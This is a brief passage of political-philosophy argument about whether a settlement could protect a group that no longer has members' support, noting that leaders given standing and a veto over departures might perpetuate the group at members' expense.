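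If nobody cares about the group any longer, the settlement could protect it only by treating it as a party with its own claims. Someone would then have to speak for it, most likely leaders who lose power when members leave. If those leaders could veto departures, they could keep the group going even if that harmed its members.
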